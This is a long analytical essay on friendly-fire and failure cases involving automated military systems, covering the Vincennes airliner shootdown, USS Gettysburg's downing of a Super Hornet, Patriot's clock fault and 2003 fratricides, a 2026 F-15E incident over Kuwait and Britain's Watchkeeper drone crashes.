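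After the shootdown, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested adding a clear "ascending" indicator to the large screen. It might have saved the airliner, but only if somebody had looked at it. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, pointed out in his review of the inquiry that Rogers's main air-defence adviser did not check the console directly in front of him. The console would have shown an altitude of about 12,000 feet, and a second look would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The adviser was relying on shouted reports from men he trusted, while also handling the radio link to headquarters. An indicator on the large screen would have had a better chance of catching his eye, or the captain's.

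Fogarty offered a simpler explanation for the reports themselves. The coordinator was calling out updates about once a mile as the aircraft approached. He may have read out falling distances that others took for altitudes, or confused the two numbers on his own console.

A third possibility is a mix-up over track numbers. Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, but USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131. The Aegis computer matched the two tracks and kept the frigate's number. At 06:51 the British warship HMS Manchester joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly military jet more than 100 miles to the south-east. Ding cites a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway in which men on Vincennes asked for an update on 4474 and got data on that jet, which was landing on a carrier.

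Some of the evidence in the official timeline fits the mix-up. At 06:52 one console selected 4474 for five seconds and showed a speed of 448 knots. The ship later reported that its supposed F-14 had been flying at 445 knots, although the airliner was flying at about 380. But 4474 dropped out of the system 40 seconds later, before or just as Rogers began receiving reports of a descent. The coordinator who made those reports also told investigators that he had noticed the new number. The mix-up may therefore explain the wrong speed better than it explains the false descent.

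Fogarty rejected a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. But 4474 had been assigned to two aircraft, so a mix-up remains possible. As Ding argues, a system that changes an aircraft's number during an engagement should alert the people using the old one, whatever effect the change had that morning.

### What auditors had written about the tests

GAO, Congress's auditor, had criticised Aegis testing for years. In 1981 it reported that only a partial system had gone to sea in 11 years of trials, and that the Navy and RCA based their confidence on tracking and simulator tests. In 1983 it found that the Navy had commissioned the first Aegis cruiser without adequately testing its combat system. Operational tests were due to start four months after the ship entered service.

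GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) appeared 23 days after the shootdown, but the auditors had finished their fieldwork in March, so hindsight did not shape their evidence. They reviewed tests of six weapons, including the version of Aegis meant for a new class of destroyer. The test results tended to overstate how well the weapons were likely to perform in combat. Every report they reviewed from the Pentagon's recently created test office to Congress was incomplete or inaccurate in ways that favoured the weapon.

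Details that Ding collected show how easy the Aegis trials could be. Targets came from a predictable direction, and crews could tell from other aircraft leaving the area that an attack was about to start. In testimony that September, GAO said of the six weapons in general that crews knew the test range too well to feel much of the stress of combat.

These criticisms mostly concern whether a ship could stop a real attack. The Vincennes error was a false alarm, so harder attacks on the test range would have exposed the problem only if harmless aircraft were flying there too. The ship's training had the same gap. In a May 1988 exercise off the Philippines, the crew had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft among normal air traffic, but they did it mainly with an encrypted IFF mode that airliners do not carry.

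At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one Gulf control centre in one week that July. Bandar Abbas had at least six airline departures scheduled on the day of the shootdown, compared with about one F-14 patrol a day over the previous week. The gun battle made an attack more likely than usual, but with so many more airliners than F-14s flying, a single momentary IFF reading was still weak evidence that the aircraft was an F-14. Fogarty recommended that future missile exercises include drones flying like airliners, close to the simulated attackers.

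### The official explanation in 1988

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had performed excellently and "functioned as designed". He found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he was given, that no US sailor had been negligent, and that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. To explain the false reports, he turned to Navy doctors who had studied combat stress, and they suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort new information to fit that expectation.

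The case for operator error is strong. Aegis recorded the climb and the correct IFF code throughout, and Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had used the system as his only source. The crew of USS Sides saw the aircraft climbing and their captain judged it no threat, though it wasn't heading for his ship. Rogers had reorganised his air-defence team for the Gulf, which put a less experienced officer at a key console. In the last two minutes that officer repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, while another operator asked more than 20 times for permission to switch on a missile-guidance radar.

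Yet working "as designed" does not mean the design was good. Ding cites later research that blames information overload and awkward displays more than collective bias. The constant button-pressing is evidence of poor training, but it also suggests that the console was hard to use under pressure. Fogarty himself recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens, make the IFF listening range follow the selected aircraft and investigate an overloaded voice circuit. He did not examine why the Navy had accepted equipment without these features.

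Ding counted over 70 references to Rogers in the 153-page report, nearly 20 to the operators' experience and none to RCA. Many of the references to Rogers only give the page of his testimony, so that count is weaker evidence than it seems. The absence of RCA matters more. Fogarty reported within a month of the shootdown, so he had time to reconstruct seven minutes of events but hardly enough to examine nearly two decades of development. He also served on the staff of Central Command, which was responsible for US forces in the Gulf.

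The senior reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have had to fire even without the F-14 label or the false report of a descent, because the aircraft was still approaching and would not answer. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". He had censured one officer, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered him to withdraw the censure, according to a memorandum released with Fogarty's findings. The officer's name is blacked out, but the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identified a Commander Lustig as the officer faulted for not verifying what he told Rogers.

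Fogarty's inquiry corrected two of Crowe's initial public claims, that the plane was diving and that it was outside its air corridor (Los Angeles Times, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*). A finding of negligence might have helped Iran and the victims' families, who later sued the United States.

### USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea

In December 2024 Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the group of ships around the carrier Harry S. Truman. The group was fighting the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that had tried to attack US naval forces more than 200 times since October 2023. On the night of 21 December the carrier's jets struck Yemen, and the Houthis replied with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew had expected. A year later the Navy published a 152-page command investigation of what followed. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports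 that the investigators considered the accident entirely avoidable.

The problems began during planning, when the carrier's air wing prepared an air-defence briefing that had not been fully approved and did not reach every unit. The cruiser Gettysburg took no part in planning the strikes. That evening, Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, failed for about three hours. When the Houthis attacked, commanders switched some of the strike jets to air defence. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to object.

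As the last jets were returning, people on Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the radar on the carrier's early-warning aircraft was also having problems. The crew labelled two approaching Super Hornets "unknown" and took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

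Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two jets within about a minute. The crew of the first jet, which was set up to refuel others, thought the missile was meant for a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected before it hit. The crew of the second jet had just taken fuel from the first and saw it explode. Their pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The second missile's motor burned out before it passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. Gettysburg targeted a third jet but did not fire.

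Seck reports that after somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, the strike group's battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. An immediate order might have come too late to prevent the second launch, but it would have protected the third jet, which was safe only because Gettysburg did not fire at it.

### Failing equipment and little joint training

Unlike the Vincennes crew, Gettysburg's crew could not rely on their system for a correct picture. Link 16 had been degrading for weeks. The IFF system intermittently displayed old data, failed to show the encrypted military mode and failed to match its replies to the right radar tracks. Many of the crew knew that it often broke down, but TWZ reports that those on duty did not know it was failing at the time, because word of the faults had not travelled properly up the chain of command.

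The absence of a friendly reply is much weaker evidence that a contact is hostile when the IFF equipment is unreliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten friendly jets approach the carrier for every enemy missile, and that missiles never reply. If a working IFF system misses 2% of friendly aircraft, a silent contact has only a 17% chance of being friendly. If a faulty system misses half of them, the chance rises to 83%. A crew that wrongly trusts its IFF system can therefore be confident that a contact is hostile when it is much more likely to be friendly.

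The crew had also practiced little with the other ships. Gettysburg had spent seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and rejoined it only days before the shootdown. A strike group official complained to investigators that a two-day joint exercise had left no time to try a different approach when something did not work.

Keeping Gettysburg in action may still have been reasonable, since a carrier under missile attack needs air defence. But commanders could have limited its fire, for example by requiring a second check before the ship fired on anything near the carrier's landing path. A check would have taken seconds that the ship might need against a real missile. Weighing those risks was a job for a commander who knew about the IFF faults, and Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the total risk.

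### How far back the investigators looked

The Gettysburg inquiry examined the state of the equipment in more depth than Fogarty's had. It linked the shootdown to faults that had built up over weeks and to people who should have reported or repaired them. But in its public summary, as quoted by Janes, the Navy attributed the accident to too little joint training, weak "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, and did not mention IFF or Link 16.

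At a briefing, officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown on correcting Aegis faults. They praised the unnamed "industry partners" who were repairing the software. Neither the 1988 inquiry nor the 2024 one scrutinized the contractor. Neither Seck nor TWZ reports a finding on who introduced the faults, whether tests had revealed them or when the Navy first knew. Without that history, it is impossible to say whether the Navy knowingly fielded defective software or discovered the defects in combat.

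Investigators judged the two captains very differently. They called Hodges's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", though they added that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy had removed him from command in January 2025. The judgements differed partly because Fogarty assessed Rogers by what his crew had told him, while the later investigators assessed Hodges by all the information available to him. Rogers would have fared worse under that stricter standard, because a console beside him showed the airliner climbing.

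The 1988 report also has many blacked-out names and passages, but readers can follow its reasoning from the timeline to the opinions and see where senior officers disagreed. The Navy withheld many of the Gettysburg conclusions, and even Hodges's name is missing. Some secrecy is justified, since details of how IFF fails would help an enemy and the names of junior sailors would add little. The Navy could still have published the ranks or roles of those it disciplined and what they did wrong.

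The U.S. Navy said only that it had taken "appropriate accountability actions". A senior officer told reporters that these covered all the operators involved and that he felt no obligation to publish the results. According to Seck, the jet crews were upset that nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat or taking responsibility, and accounts they had shared with squadron mates ended up on social media months before the report came out. The published version does not show whether the Navy punished anyone for leaving the IFF faults unrepaired, or only the people at the consoles that night.

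## Patriot missile batteries: known faults in 1991 and 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main mobile defence against aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, a control van with a small crew, and several launchers. A computer sorts the radar contacts into types, such as aircraft and ballistic missiles, and guides the interceptors. The Army has used Patriot since the early 1980s, and Raytheon is the main contractor.

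Patriot's best-known accidents came from opposite errors. In February 1991, a battery in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, batteries mistook two friendly jets for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Before each accident, people in the Army knew about at least some of the faults involved.

### The clock at Dhahran

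Engineers designed Patriot for a war in Europe, where it would shoot at Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound and move every few hours to avoid detection. In the 1991 Gulf War, batteries stayed in place for days, defending airfields, ports and cities against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which flew at about five times the speed of sound. These conditions made a small rounding error in the software dangerous.

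GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes how the error arose. When the radar detects an object that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be on the radar's next scan. It then processes only radar returns from the range gate, a small region around that point. If a return comes from inside the gate, the computer confirms the Scud and can engage it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer ignores the Scud's return and loses the target.

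To make the prediction, the computer needed the missile's velocity and the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so after an hour it stood at 36,000. The computer converted this count into seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. But one tenth cannot be written exactly in binary, just as one third cannot be written exactly in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the computer dropped the remaining digits and used a number slightly smaller than one tenth.

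Each tick of the clock therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. In 100 hours the clock ticked 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3.6 million times, which adds up to an error of about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO's auditors calculated how far the gate would move:

| Hours of continuous running | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
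| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances assume a speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far too much. The shift for an aircraft flying at twice the speed of sound would be only about 9 metres after the system had run for four hours. Trials under the designers' expected conditions would probably not have exposed the fault.

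The slow clock evidently affected the computer's predictions, probably because some parts of the software converted time more precisely than others. A prediction depends on the interval between two times, so equal errors in both would have cancelled.

### Two weeks' warning

The Army learned of the problem from Israel, whose commanders had attached portable data recorders to their Patriots. The system had no built-in recorder, and American commanders chose not to attach portable ones because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down. On 11 February 1991 the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours.

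Officials at the office told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so a shift of 20% after eight hours becomes 50% after twenty. The Army did not do this calculation before the attack. Its officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews ran their batteries for less than eight hours at a time.

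Officials corrected the software quickly, releasing a new version on 16 February. On 21 February they sent Patriot users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the gate and that a software change was coming. They did not specify how long was too long. Officials told GAO they had seen no need for more detail because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets.

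By 25 February, Alpha Battery, which protected the air base at Dhahran, had been running for over 100 hours, so it must have been switched on by about the day of the message. Its range gate was now off by five times what the system could tolerate, and the battery did not engage the Scud that hit an Army barracks that day. The missile killed 28 people and wounded 97, and no other attack in the war killed more Americans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, after ten days in which the Army had to arrange flights and road transport in a war zone.

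The crew could have reset the clock to zero by switching the computer off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds. A message telling every battery to do this every eight hours would have kept the error within safe limits until the software arrived. The programmers finished their work in five days, and the slow delivery is at least understandable. The vague warning is harder to excuse, since the Army already had the data to give crews a specific limit in hours.

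GAO did not say who should be held accountable for the warning. The congressman who requested the audit had asked what caused the failure and what the Army had done to correct it, so assigning blame was outside the auditors' remit.

### Three incidents in 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

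On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer labelled it an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and Dave Williams instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, explains why the Patriot system labelled the jet an anti-radiation missile. The computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to cover the many types available worldwide, and a jet coming in to land could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have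 been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado was silent probably because its IFF equipment had lost power, a failure that did not always trigger a cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the flight. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes.

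The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. This may have made it harder to get the Mode 1 codes, and it left the crew without a wider picture of the air traffic. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, points out that the battery was left with only one way to identify friendly aircraft, the encrypted reply, which failed. Commanders had still allowed the battery to fire in self-defence.

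About two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot believed an enemy missile system was targeting him and fired a missile at the battery, but nobody was hurt.

On 2 April 2003 a battery near Karbala in central Iraq mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi ballistic missile and alerted a command centre, whose staff made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. The two reports made everyone more confident that the aircraft was a missile, according to US Central Command findings reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The command centre ordered two missiles launched, and they killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

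The two batteries may have been wrong for the same reason. Jeffrey Ding explains in *Machine Failing* that when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false ballistic missile tracks, or "ghost tracks". In that case, agreement between two batteries is poor evidence that the target is a missile. Suppose each battery wrongly labels one aircraft in 1,000 as a missile. If the errors are independent, both batteries will mislabel the same aircraft one time in a million, but if interference between the radars causes both errors, the rate may be nearly one in 1,000.

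People approved both fatal launches, but the computer had labelled the targets, and the crews had little time or information to reject its labels. The British inquiry put the decision time for the Tornado at about one minute, while John Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army, put it at under ten seconds. They may have been timing different parts of the engagement. The difference matters because the British inquiry thought the computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado if the crew had waited for its flight path to change.

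### What the Army knew before the invasion

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that Mode 4 IFF had worked very poorly. The panel wrote that this was "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had shown the same thing. Its members were puzzled that the fault had never attracted enough support for a lasting repair. Part of the reason may be that IFF depends on equipment in the aircraft of several services and countries as well as in the battery, so no single programme could fix it.

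The Army also knew that Patriot sometimes mislabelled aircraft. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, reviewed 20 years of test reports and found that the problem had appeared in a series of operational tests. Software upgrades did not fully correct it, and training and operating procedures did not include the warnings. Testers had assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody had tested whether they could.

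The Army taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. Hawley thinks Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 encouraged this attitude. Training consisted largely of drills with set routines, and the Army often gave key posts to inexperienced people. The Patriot crews believed incorrect information from their computer, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had misread accurate data.

The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic and said this would suit a heavy missile attack. Before the invasion, commanders could not know how many missiles Iraq would fire, and they worried about chemical warheads, so their preference for speed was reasonable at first. After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, they had direct evidence of the danger to their own aircraft. The public summaries by the Defense Science Board and the Ministry of Defence do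 not record what, if anything, commanders changed in the 11 days before White's death.

Pilots also worried about American Patriots. In his last email home, White listed avoiding them among his main concerns, UPI (2003) reported three weeks after he died. Ding writes that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them. Each lock-on was a near miss, and counting them would have given commanders an estimate of the risk before anyone was killed.

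### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in the coalition's 41,000 sorties, or one per 20,500. About 60 Patriot fire units were in the region. If every unit had seen every flight, there would have been almost 2.5 million chances for a mistake, and the Defense Science Board also put the possible number in the millions. On that generous count, the rate was less than one friendly aircraft shot down per million chances.

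Two of the 11 targets that American batteries engaged were friendly. These errors were rare, but they made up a large share of the engagements because there were only nine enemy missiles to stop.

The base rate was even less favourable for anti-radiation missiles. In their 11 engagements, American crews fired at nine real ballistic missiles, an F/A-18 misidentified as a ballistic missile, and a Tornado misidentified as an anti-radiation missile. One case can't establish a rate, but a friendly jet could meet the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile while landing, and no American battery turned out to need to shoot down a real one.

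Measuring the risk of a shootdown directly would have taken more test flights than anyone could afford. To show with 95% confidence that such an accident happens no more than once in 20,500 flights, testers would need about 61,500 flights without one. But they could have counted wrong labels and IFF sets that did not reply, which are much more common than shootdowns and had already appeared in exercises and tests. The Army needed to know how often the two problems would occur together over a crowded war zone, and whether a crew would notice when they did.

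Published accounts give two different failure rates for Patriot in 2003:

| Source | Incidents counted | Total counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley | Tornado and F/A-18 | 11 engagements by US batteries | 18% |
| *Machine Failing* | Tornado, F/A-18 and F-16 | 12 engagements | 25% |

Hawley's figure is the share of American Patriot engagements that were against friendly aircraft. Ding adds the F-16 incident to both the errors and the total, although the battery did not fire and was the target. Ding's figure is useful as a count of dangerous misidentifications but is a poor estimate of how often a Patriot launch was a mistake. It also leaves out any other friendly aircraft that Patriot radars locked on to without consequences.

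Neither percentage is precise, because there were so few engagements. Two errors in 11 are consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 52% (95% confidence). Both percentages also depend on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, Hawley's rate would have been about 2%, but the danger to each friendly pilot would have been the same.

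Reporting friendly-fire errors and missed missiles separately is more informative. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties. Against ballistic missiles, it had eight confirmed successes and one probable success in nine engagements, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. Nine successes in a row are consistent with a miss rate of up to 28%, but they are good evidence that the defence was worth having. Switching Patriot off to protect pilots would have exposed troops on the ground to missiles. Safer options included narrower criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles and protected corridors for returning aircraft, which the Defense Science Board recommended after the war.

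### What Britain could find out

The Royal Air Force and the US Army investigated the Tornado shootdown in parallel, and both governments announced results on 14 May 2004. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported the American conclusion that the Tornado's IFF had failed, which led Patriot to misidentify it. The US investigators also found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent, and the Army disciplined nobody.

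The British inquiry agreed that the crew had obeyed their rules, but it also asked whether the rules were sound. It listed eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot: the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation and its IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's faulty IFF, the planning of air routes and misleading instructions to aircrew. Planners had set the return route without taking account of the Patriots' positions and range. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame."

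The classified American report was harsher than the press release suggested. Hawley quotes an Army board of inquiry as concluding that Patriot was "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". This is similar to the British criticism of the training, but stronger. Hawley's study appeared three years after American officials had told the public that a transponder was broken and the crew had followed procedures.

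British investigators examined the wreckage and the flight recorder, read statements from American witnesses and praised the US Army's help. Even so, the inquiry took 12 months, against a Ministry of Defence target of 14 weeks. According to the House of Commons *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*, the inquiry had to wait for a technical study of the Tornado's IFF and had trouble getting American data in a format that British systems could read. In 1991, an ally's recordings had alerted the US Army to Patriot's clock fault during the six-week war.

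The British could not make the US Army change anything, but they asked their liaison officers at US Central Command to follow up on what the Americans did after the report. The published British summary does not explain who chose such broad criteria or why nobody narrowed them for Iraq. Britain could therefore establish the causes of the shootdown in some detail, but not which American officials had accepted the risk.

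At an inquest in October 2006, the British coroner Andrew Walker called the deaths "entirely avoidable" (BBC News, *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'*, 2006). He criticised the decision to put an isolated battery so close to a busy flight path and said its crew had been inadequately trained. The military inquiry had described the crew as fully trained, but in the wrong things. They had learned to recognise generic threats, with little attention to false alarms or to the missiles Iraq actually had.

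Walker also handled other cases in which American forces had killed Britons by mistake, and the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official inquiry into the war, describes how little help he got. An allied court could evidently learn much less than an allied military board. For the inquest into the death of Lance Corporal Hull, a British soldier, the United States supplied a report with whole pages blacked out and would not send witnesses to the incident. In February 2007 the US Deputy Defense Secretary told British officials that he could not agree in principle to give coroners classified information in future cases. American officials worried about what material they might have to hand over and whether their personnel might face civil claims in Britain. Britain was in a weak position to complain because it had no formal process for sending its own troops to American inquests.

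White's family received no fuller explanation, although they were American. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, partly because its commander had asked for a review. The public summary did not explain how the operators had mistaken a jet for a faster missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported a finding, also without details, that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures. Central Command nevertheless decided that no discipline was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the young soldiers responsible. The family later sued Raytheon.

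### Three explanations

Researchers have proposed several general theories of accidents with complex technology, and Ding tests three of them on the Patriot cases in *Machine Failing*.

According to the theory of normal accidents, accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In these systems, parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and one event triggers the next before people can work out what is going wrong. The F/A-18 shootdown fits the theory well. Two radars may have interfered with each other, and within seconds the resulting errors had passed through three groups of people who took one another's reports as confirmation.

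The theory fits the other cases less well. At Dhahran the Army had understood the fault and written a correction before the attack. In the Tornado case several failures coincided, but some of them were connected. The missing communications equipment cut the crew off from the wider air picture and probably contributed to the lack of Mode 1 codes. Planners could have foreseen that a battery without this equipment would be bad at recognising friendly aircraft, and could have restricted its fire until the equipment arrived.

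A more optimistic school studies high-reliability organisations, such as the US Navy's aircraft carrier crews, which run dangerous technology with few accidents. Its researchers credit habits such as learning from small failures, deferring to experienced people and letting authority move to whoever understands the problem. The Army did badly by this standard, because it used rote drills, put novices in key posts and kept test results out of its training. It had also declined to record how its batteries performed in 1991.

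Ding underrates the theory by arguing that better organisation would have helped only a little, since even experienced operators would have had very little time to overrule the computer. If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, experienced operators who had practised spotting false alarms might have waited for the label to change. The organisation also includes the staff who decide what crews should know. An organisation that took the Israeli data seriously would have told crews to restart their computers, which counts against Ding's claim that no improvement in the Army's culture or structure could have prevented the deaths at Dhahran.

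Ding's own explanation begins years earlier, when the Army and its contractors decided what the software would do. They usually followed the waterfall model, in which engineers wrote the requirements, then designed, built and tested the system in a fixed sequence. Soldiers tried it only near the end, when changes were expensive. Ding quotes Hawley's memory of an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

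This explains a good deal about 2003. Tests revealed the labelling problem after the basic design was settled, and the developers left operators to deal with the software's errors. It also explains how the clock fault got into the system, since the designers had not imagined crews running a battery for days. It explains less well why the fault was still there on 25 February 1991. The project office changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict and corrected the clock within five days of receiving the data, so feedback from users led to quick fixes once somebody had recorded it.

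Hawley writes that the Army's air-defence community went along with the developers' lack of urgency about mislabelled aircraft. Some of these users could have demanded a correction but chose to accept the problem. Consulting users earlier helps only if they know how the system fails and are willing to insist on repairs.

Problems persisted in a 2006 test of new software that the Army had written to address the faults of 2003. The Army was also trying out a larger command post to give crews a better picture of the air. Hawley's team saw that soldiers preparing for the test were completing the scheduled training without reaching the required standard. During the test, friendly-fire errors and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software to units nevertheless stated that all was well and mostly ignored the problems with the crews. Army evaluators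 had concluded that the existing training standard did not prepare operators well enough for the new version.

Ding's theory best explains, of the three, why Patriot had these faults, while research on high-reliability organisations better explains why the crews did not know about them. Changing how the Army buys software would not have been enough by itself, because the 2006 test gave officials clear evidence from users before release and they still played it down.

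### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Patriot's reputation influenced early guesses about a more recent accident, which commentators soon blamed on Patriot software. On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Janes reported that neither CENTCOM nor Kuwait at first identified the unit that had fired.

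Within about a day, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had shot down all three jets, citing three people familiar with initial accounts. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* could not confirm the report but noted that damage to one jet was consistent with an attack by another plane. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* gave a similar account, but they were sure only that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was under suspicion. Central Command would not comment while it was investigating.

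On 17 June, Iranian state television broadcast an interview with three pilots who said they had bombed a US base in Kuwait from two low-flying F-5 jets. They claimed their raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the F-15Es, according to Janes. An attack by enemy fighters would help explain why a pilot mistook friendly jets for hostile ones, but the Iranians had an obvious reason to take credit and could hardly have known what the Kuwaiti pilot was thinking.

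The evidence therefore points to a Kuwaiti pilot rather than Patriot, but it comes from anonymous accounts of early findings, so the attribution is provisional. Even if the pilot fired every missile, software may have contributed. A ground controller or a shared radar picture could have marked the F-15Es as hostile, or their IFF replies may not have got through. American investigators would need Kuwait's radio recordings and radar data to find out, so they would depend on an ally's cooperation, as the British did in 2003.

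## The Watchkeeper drone and Britain's military safety regulator

Five of the British Army's Watchkeeper drones crashed between October 2014 and June 2018. Watchkeeper was an unarmed surveillance aircraft with a wingspan of about 11 metres. It took off and landed automatically while a crew supervised from a ground cabin. All five crashes happened in peacetime, in or just off Wales and England, so investigators could download flight data, interview crews and check weather records. They traced two of the crashes, a year apart, to the same flaw in the landing software.

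### From the Nimrod crash to duty holders

The system that investigated Watchkeeper grew out of an earlier accident. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a hot air duct. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

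The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to review the accident. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the danger. The people who wrote and checked it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the work as a formality. Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name, in the ministry and in two companies. Most had worked on or overseen the safety case, but he faulted two former heads of defence logistics over cuts and reorganisation. He also called for a regulator independent of the people who buy and fly military aircraft. The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 and made it part of a wider Defence Safety Authority in 2015.

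Under this system, a military aircraft needs a release to service, the document that authorises its use and sets its limits. The current regulation, *RA1021 Issue 6*, requires the office that issues the release to give independent safety assurance to the duty holders, the named commanders responsible for the risk to life from flying the aircraft. They must understand that risk and reduce it as far as reasonably practicable before accepting it, and under *RA1210 Issue 8* they always remain accountable for it. For Watchkeeper, the head of Joint Helicopter Command was the operating duty holder, with a more junior duty holder below him.

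A duty holder is responsible for accepting risks, a job that nobody clearly had for Patriot's identification faults. But he can only accept a risk if somebody has told him about it.

### How the drone detected the ground

Thales UK won the Watchkeeper contract in 2005 and based the drone on the Hermes 450, made by the Israeli company Elbit. The Hermes had a mechanical switch on its landing gear that closed when the wheels touched the ground. Some of these switches had failed, and rough airstrips would have made damage more likely, so Thales removed the switch and relied on software to infer a landing from other sensors.

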